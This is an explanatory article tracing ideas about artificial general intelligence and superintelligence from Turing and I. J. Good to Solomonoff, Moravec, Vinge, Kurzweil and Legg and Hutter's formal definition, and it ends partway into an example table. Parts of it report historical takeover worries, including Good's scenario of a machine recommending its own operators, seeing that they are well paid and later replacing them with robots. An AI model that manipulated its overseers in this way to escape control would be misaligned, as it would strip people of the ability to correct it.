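# Artificial general intelligence and the prospect of systems thousands of times more intelligent than humans

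## The terms, and the first arguments that machines could surpass people (1951 to 1965)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that matches a person across most mental tasks. Superintelligence means a general system far more capable than people in virtually every field. For decades both were subjects for mathematicians, philosophers and novelists, but several large technology companies now work towards them, and their managers describe both as near. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. There is no agreed scale for measuring such a multiple.

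Elon Musk declared the same day that superintelligence was already here, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. Common Dreams collected replies to Wang, including one from the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence coming. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, had said in September, in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

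### Narrow, general and super

The most common scheme divides AI into three phases. The first is narrow AI, which is competent at only one kind of task, such as a chess program that can beat every grandmaster but cannot write a letter. The second is AGI. The nearest things to it so far are general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, which can draft a contract, translate it and repair a computer program. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, by working with Claude. Whether such a model already counts as AGI depends on the definition. The third phase is superintelligence, and the field has not agreed on any example of it.

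The blogger Tim Urban did most to spread the scheme, through *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part essay on the site Wait But Why. It described a path from ANI (artificial narrow intelligence) through AGI to ASI (artificial superintelligence). Urban did not invent these categories, and he took the definition of superintelligence from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Within months Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended the essay to lay readers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and Knowledge at Wharton presented the same three categories to business readers. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, judged that the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier.

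Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, also had corrections. Urban had defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds a person at a specific thing. Muehlhauser replied that this was the goal, and that many narrow systems fell short of it. In May 2015 computers reliably beat people at chess but not yet at the board game Go (he expected that they soon would, and within a year one had beaten a leading professional). His other correction was that most advances in narrow AI probably contribute nothing to general AI, because their methods turn out to be dead ends.

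The phases are better understood as parts of a continuum, along which progress is uneven. A system can be superhuman at one task and weak at another. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, pointed out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first human-level machine will be far better than people at many of them, because it will have mastered the easier skills long before the hardest. By that definition, AGI would already resemble superintelligence when it arrived. Present systems are also uneven. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, describes models that solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

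Superintelligence, at the far end of the scheme, is defined even more vaguely. Urban used the term for anything from a computer slightly smarter than a person to one trillions of times smarter. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". The Future of Life Institute's petition against building it describes outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and the physicist Max Tegmark gave CBS News the example of AIs that are collectively smarter than all eight billion people combined. Tegmark's example sets a much higher bar than a comparison with the best individual, because groups can do things that no individual can, such as designing a modern computer chip.

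### How today's models are made and used

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a training program feeds the network a very large body of data, mostly text and computer code, and has it predict each piece from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The network acquires something that works like the rules of grammar or chemistry, though nobody writes them in, because this improves its predictions. For example, a system that can follow a proof can more easily predict its next line.

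Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries actions, and the training program adjusts it towards those that earn reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often assign the reward by checking the answer or running the code. Conversations have no such check, so developers use ratings from people or from another model.

Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Developers get it by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A finished model also needs compute, and it often does better on a hard problem if it has enough to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

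Most people first used these models as chatbots, but the same model can serve as an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps. A user sets a goal, such as finding the fault in a program, and the surrounding software gives the model that goal and a list of tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or someone stops it. Several agents can also divide a task and exchange messages about it.

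A trained model is a file of numbers, so its owner can store it indefinitely and run thousands of copies at once. Alan Turing based an argument on similar properties in 1951, when a computer filled a room and had far less memory than a modern wristwatch.

### Turing's lecture of 1951

Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, made the argument in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He gave it on The '51 Society, a BBC programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. His heretical claim was that engineers could build machines that simulate the human mind very closely. Such a machine would start simple and learn from experience, rather than have all its knowledge written in beforehand. A teacher would train it using two controls that stood for pleasure and pain.

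Turing then assumed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should therefore, at some stage, "expect the machines to take control". He referred listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines to prevent that outcome.

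*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser published as lukeprog (2012), begins with an 1863 article in which Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy" over the world and called for the destruction of every one of them. Butler was extrapolating from steam engines, while Turing had a particular kind of machine in mind and gave reasons why it should overtake people. He argued that a machine could keep learning, whereas a human expert's skill ends with the expert and each new generation has to start again from school.

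Turing thought machines would not take long to surpass people, but he gave no mechanism that would make it happen quickly. He also gave no reason why more capable machines would end up in control. People have often been ruled by others less clever than themselves, so an argument that clever machines will rule has to show why they would try, or why people would let them.

Turing had already mentioned the obvious remedy in another BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species "feel greatly humbled". His unease in that talk was as much about human standing as about human safety. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes the passage as an early warning of superintelligence and sets it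 beside the work of I. J. Good.

### Good's argument of 1965

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war, gave a reason why machine intelligence might increase quickly. The mathematician John von Neumann had made a similar argument about automata in lectures in 1949. He said that an automaton below a certain complexity can only build automata simpler than itself, but that above this level the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Good applied the idea to intelligence in a 1959 report for IBM on perceptrons, an early type of neural network, where he proposed that a good enough machine could start designing a better one.

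Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, outlined how machines could speed up science. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then reach the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had.

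The version that everyone quotes is a single paragraph in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, with the assumption that such a machine is possible made explicit, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and people can build one.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
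3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good defended the first step elsewhere in the paper. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains were easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. If so, human-level intelligence would be a stage on the way to something more useful.

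Good also described what the machine would probably look like. Computers might eventually switch a million times as fast as neurons, but the human cortex has billions of neurons working at the same time (Good's figure was about five billion), so the machine would need to do a vast number of things in parallel. He expected a very large artificial neural network that was very good at ordinary language and learned, as a child does, from positive and negative reinforcement. This is close to the models of 2026, except that Good imagined tiny radio transmitters linking the artificial neurons. His predicted dates were much less accurate. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it would more likely than not exist by the end of the century.

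Good expressed both hope and fear about intelligent machines from the start. He opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world, which had been estimated at no less than £100,000 million. He added that this value might be positive or negative, since the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. The 1962 chapter describes a milder mix of benefits and harms. Medicine makes giant strides every month, but the end of disease brings overpopulation, efficient robots bring unemployment, and the machines have to give political advice to make up for the trouble they have caused. In the 1959 report, Good had described the alternatives as "Utopia" and "the extermination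 of the human race", and said that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

### Where later critics attack

People who doubt that machines will become general at all dispute the first step, that people can build a machine better than anyone at everything intellectual. Good considered the possibility that machines would reach a ceiling and remain "fantastically useful" stores of information with only a modicum of intelligence, but he thought this unlikely. Disputes about what "general" means, and which tests would reveal it, also concern this step. Good's wording of the step has a weakness, because he compared the machine with any one man. Large organisations design computers, and a machine that surpasses each engineer individually might still be less capable than all of them together.

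Those who expect slow progress usually dispute the second step. Design is an intellectual activity, but designers also have to build things and wait to see whether they work. Urban had imagined a system that reaches 170,000 times human intelligence after one ninety-minute leap. Muehlhauser answered that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that for a fast enough machine even a one-second experiment is slow. Wang made a similar point in a November 2026 post but drew a more dramatic conclusion. He wrote that what still separates models from surpassing people in every field is no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

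The third step, the explosion, follows only if improvements keep coming. Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen but gave no rate. If every round of redesign added half as much as the round before, the total would level off, and formal models of self-improvement are meant to settle whether returns shrink in this way. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter, the editor warned that certain scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, later raised a more exact objection from the theory of computation, that many problems probably have no fast general solution, however clever the solver. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, accepted the mathematics but denied that it was decisive. They argued that an intelligence explosion in their sense requires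 only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who face the same hard problems.

The whole benefit depends on the machine being docile, a condition that people who quote the paragraph tend to leave out, as the science writer James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good did not say how to meet it. His wording implies that people would not know how to control the machine until it told them, so they would have to trust it before they could check it. In 1970 he returned to Turing's remedy of cutting the power and found it too simple. lukeprog quotes him as arguing that a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots, and that people had to watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

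By 1998 Good had become much less hopeful. He wrote a short autobiography when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, and Barrat later found it among Good's papers. In it, Good recalled the sentence about human survival that opened his 1965 paper. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between nations would keep anyone from stopping a takeover by the machines.

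## The first calculations of how far machines would surpass people (1985 to 2005)

Good gave no rate for his intelligence explosion. Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on machines that learn general rules from examples, tried to calculate one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil then made their own forecasts. All four relied on the falling price of computing, and several of the dates they predicted have passed.

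### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described seven milestones, lettered A to G. A was the Dartmouth summer study group of 1956, from which he dated modern AI. The next three would be a general theory of problem solving (B), a machine that could usefully work on improving itself (C), and a machine that could read almost any English text and absorb the contents (D). E would be a machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for. F would be a machine about as capable as the whole computer science community, and G would be many times as capable as that community.

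Solomonoff thought the general theory might take anywhere from one to fifty years. He expected milestones C and D five or ten years after that, E a few years later, and F about ten years after E. He thought the step from E to F needed no new idea, because at most several thousand people advance computer science and ten thousand copies of a human-level machine would equal them.

To find how long the step from F to G would take, he started the clock when a community's worth of machines would cost $100 million. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with a starting value of 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff then wrote two equations:

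- dc/dt = R·x
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The same spending adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years, so Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years.

The equations combine into one. Since dx/dt = A·c·x and R·x = dc/dt, it follows that R·dx/dt = A·c·dc/dt. Integrating from the starting values gives

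dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

For any positive R, the c² term makes c infinite after a finite time, which is Solomonoff's infinity point.

A simpler case shows why. A quantity that doubles every four years grows exponentially. Its growth rate is constant, and it is finite at every date. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to the quantity, each doubling of the quantity also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one. Infinitely many doublings then fit into eight years (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8), and the quantity passes every finite value within that time.

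| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Growth rate proportional to size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | infinite |

Exponential growth obeys dy/dt = ky, while the faster kind, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth, obeys dy/dt = ky². In hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal 1/y changes at the rate −(dy/dt)/y², which equals −k. It therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at time 1/(k·y₀), where y₀ is the starting value, and at that point y is infinite. In the table, k is 1/8 and y₀ is 1, so this happens after eight years.

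Solomonoff published waiting times to the infinity point of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Exact integration gives slightly less: 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the budget.

To get a calendar date, he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, which put ten thousand brains at $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then make R equal to 0.1, and the infinity point would come about 11 years later, around 2036.

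He did not expect anything to become infinite, since infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, which would be like receiving relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and digital computers in a single year. He thought the weak point was his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would find more. His equations also assume that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, which is no longer taken for granted in later models of self-improvement.

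### How much computing does a brain do?

Solomonoff's price for a brain was a guess. Moravec had been trying to calculate the computing power of a brain since the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereoscopic vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

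Moravec's best-known method starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it is one of the few pieces of the nervous system whose job engineers had also programmed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
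2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10⁹) instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain should therefore take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no measurement of that efficiency, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate.

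Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is the least reliable step. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He had earlier got 10¹² by comparing switching in brains and in circuits. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

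Later estimates have diverged. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by a group that studies AI forecasts, found published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a standard measure of computing speed. Much of the gap exists because some people estimate what it takes to copy a brain's biology, which requires far more computing than matching its performance at tasks. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing speed needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. The three levels that their workshop participants found most plausible required 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They add that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal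 brains more than computing speed does.

The most thorough study of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance at tasks is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after talking with more than 30 experts. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

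There is still no consensus on the brain's computing power. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates roughly 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) keeps Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and warns that brains work on very different principles from computers. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is within Carlsmith's range, but any forecast that divides by the brain's computing power is uncertain by at least several factors of ten.

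### Vinge: a faster mind and a better one

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes how uncertain these estimates were at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, and that the machines might therefore be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

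He still predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI, from large computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain. The first three depended largely on hardware, and his main evidence was that hardware had improved steadily for several decades. He expected the software to take longer, with many false starts, so human-level machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

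Vinge called the event the Singularity, meaning a point after which people's existing models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than they are is driving events. He did not mean that any quantity becomes infinite. He wrote that a novelist trying to imagine the world beyond that point runs into an opaque wall.

Vinge's most useful contribution was to distinguish between weak and strong superhumanity, which the hardware calculations do not do. A mind like a person's that ran a million times faster would have weak superhumanity, and could do years of thinking in a few minutes. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, not merely a faster one. Vinge asked the reader to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and questioned whether a thousand years of living as a dog would "add up to any human insight". He thought the result might be different if someone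 first cleverly rewired the dog's mind.

The example shows why a multiple of intelligence is hard to interpret. A dog's mind sped up a thousandfold would perform a thousand times as many mental operations in the same time, yet it may never understand a contract. A fast human mind could do a great deal, since human thought already covers science and engineering. But Vinge observed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. He wrote of a willing slave with "1000 times your capabilities in every way", without defining what the thousand would measure.

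### Kurzweil's billion

Kurzweil did say what he was counting. In *The Singularity Is Near*, his book of 2005, he dated the Singularity to 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) traces the steps through the book. With the brain estimate and population filled in, they are:

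1. One brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil's sources gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and he raised the figure to be cautious.
2. There are about 10¹⁰ people, in round numbers. All human brains together therefore perform 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. A thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s.
4. The world spent over $10¹¹ a year on computing in 2005 and will spend $10¹² a year by 2030.
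5. A trillion dollars is a billion purchases of a thousand dollars each. In the mid-2040s they will buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second, which is a billion times the human total.

The arithmetic is right, and it shows that the result depends almost entirely on the price of computing. Once a thousand dollars buys as much calculation as all human brains perform, the billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in the world's yearly spending on computing. Reaching that level from 10¹⁷ requires computing per dollar to improve a billionfold in about 12 to 15 years, or to double every five or six months. Kurzweil also gave a more optimistic starting figure of 10²⁰, based on specialised chips and idle computers on the internet, but this still requires a doubling every seven to nine months. Moravec put the rate in the late 1990s, already a fast period, at one doubling a year.

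The billion also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil thought that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which would reduce the billion to a million. The middle of Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures, 10²², would reduce it to a thousand. Kurzweil had already argued that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, but that estimate relies on the same price trend.

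AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil compared a year's production of computing power with the total power of living brains, although this may not matter much if hardware lasts only a few years. More seriously, he gave no reason for choosing a billion. By his own figures, the machines built each year in the early 2030s would already equal all human brains in computing power, and it is unclear why that would not transform the world.

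Energy is another difficulty. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI hardware in 2026. At that rate, Kurzweil's 10³⁵ operations a second would draw 10²³ watts, while humanity's total energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Better chips would help, but the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at a given temperature. Even if each operation erased only one bit at that minimum, the machines built in 2045 would need about 14 times all the energy that people use today. Kurzweil expected to avoid the limit through reversible computing, in which the machine keeps its intermediate results and erases almost nothing, so his figure of a billion depends on that technology as well as on cheaper computers.

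### What counting operations leaves out

The brain estimates and the forecasts based on them treat operations per second as a stand-in for intelligence. Moravec found some evidence for this in robot vision, which had improved as computers got faster. A million instructions per second were enough to track a white line, and a hundred million were enough to follow a road. With more computing power, programs that learned from examples also beat ones that experts had tuned by hand. In 1998 he predicted that big computers would process large training sets and that developers would copy the finished programs into many smaller machines, which is close to how companies make and distribute AI models today.

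But hardware is useless without software. The Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, some 400 times Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, and no one knew how to make it do everything a person can. Creating the software can also take far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needed about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but about 10¹⁹ for its training. A chip performs the same number of operations a second whether it runs a poor model or a good one. Later forecasters try to allow for this by counting better algorithms as extra hardware, in a measure called effective compute.

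Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because brain scanners and databases were improving exponentially. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Developers instead got capable models by training neural networks on text, without first working out how the brain works. This counts against Kurzweil's argument about software, but his forecast could still be right.

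Kurzweil sometimes mixed up speed and quality, too. A passage quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and 1,000 times faster. A year, he wrote, would be "like a millennium for them". That result follows from the speed alone, and the thousandfold increase in intelligence adds nothing to it, because Kurzweil had no way to convert intelligence into progress.

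### The forecasts in December 2026

Moravec's most accurate predictions were about hardware. In the 1980s he forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a single chip at about that price performed 10¹⁴. Moravec later forecast 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 machine by about 2030, which required only a further tenfold fall in price.

His forecast about robots failed. In 2000 he thought that "universal robots", which people could program for almost any simple chore, might exist by 2010, with computers that performed 5,000 million instructions a second. Personal computers soon passed that speed, but the robots did not appear, so they needed more than processing power. He also expected machines to develop in roughly the order that animals did, from lizard to mouse to monkey to human, with abstract reasoning last. Instead, programs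 without bodies were proving new theorems by 2026.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. He thought it reasonable to expect the capacity of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, to cost $1,000 by around 2020. The chip that Carlsmith priced in 2020 delivered about 10¹³ per $1,000, a thousand times less. Sharma reports that by 2026 a single AI accelerator could perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second, but that is data-centre equipment and costs far more than $1,000.

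His figure for the early 2030s, new hardware each year capable of at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, looks more attainable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is several thousand times below his figure, but Epoch AI also estimates that capacity tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass 10²⁶ in about 2034. Reaching 10³⁵ by 2045 would then require capacity to grow more than sixfold a year for eleven years.

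Two of Kurzweil's predictions, both with a deadline of 2029, are still open. One is that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Whether a computer has already passed depends on the rules. The other, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. The book also says that Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86% accurate in 2010, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

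Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, and no system existed by then that the field agreed was generally superhuman. But he had forecast only the means to create one, and some of the chips and methods of 2023 may turn out to be those means. His outer limit of 2030 has not passed.

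## The term "artificial general intelligence" and a mathematical definition of it (1997 to 2011)

Forecasters who counted operations per second could say when a computer would be as fast as a brain, but not what else it would need to be as intelligent as a person. Between 1997 and 2011, a small group of researchers named what was missing "artificial general intelligence", and two of them wrote an equation to define it. The term is now in everyday use. The equation is known mainly to specialists, although one of the largest AI companies still uses it to describe where the technology could lead.

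### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating factories, or an arms industry fully automated by AI, would make a military confrontation between equal powers unstable, because neither side could risk starting its build-up second. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud used the term in passing, and it did not spread.

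Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term again in about 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too provocative because it implied that narrower systems, such as chess programs, were not real AI. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the phrase but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

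The new term contrasted with "narrow AI". Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with that term. Its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd description of a program that had beaten the world chess champion, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

To build a community around the term, Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and annual conferences began in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said the workshop showed him that many AI researchers privately had AGI ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations. The conferences were open to every approach, and researchers could use the term for a shared goal without agreeing on a method or a definition.

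Goertzel liked that the term echoed the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He was less happy with "general", because no real system will ever be equally good at every problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate about general intelligence has mostly not drawn on psychologists' research. Legg was an exception. He and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, began with what psychologists had written.

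### Intelligence as an equation

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of expert definitions and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted an absolute scale that could cover a fly, a person and any possible computer. An IQ score was unsuitable because it compares a person with other people, while the range of machine performance is enormous and changes with every new technology.

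Their setting is the one engineers use for reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain it to the agent in words, and the same scheme works for animals.

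The measure is written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
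- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Chance is allowed, as long as a program can calculate the odds.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

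The cap on rewards determines how the definition compares early gains with late ones. The usual method is to reduce the value of a reward by a fixed percentage for each step of delay, but at 5% a step the agent effectively looks only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require looking further ahead. With a cap, the timing is built into each environment, so the definition doesn't need a discount rate.

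The environments need weights because E is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the best. They illustrate this with a question from an intelligence test: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. People who design such tests treat a preference for the simpler rule as part of intelligence, and an agent that shares this preference scores higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

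A simplified example with only three environments and invented program lengths shows how the sum behaves. One environment rewards the agent for pressing the left button, another rewards it for alternating between left and right, and the third is chess. The example compares two agents, a simple learner that picks up easy patterns but cannot play chess and a perfect chess program that is nearly useless at anything else.

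| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Learner's score | Chess program's reward | Chess program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
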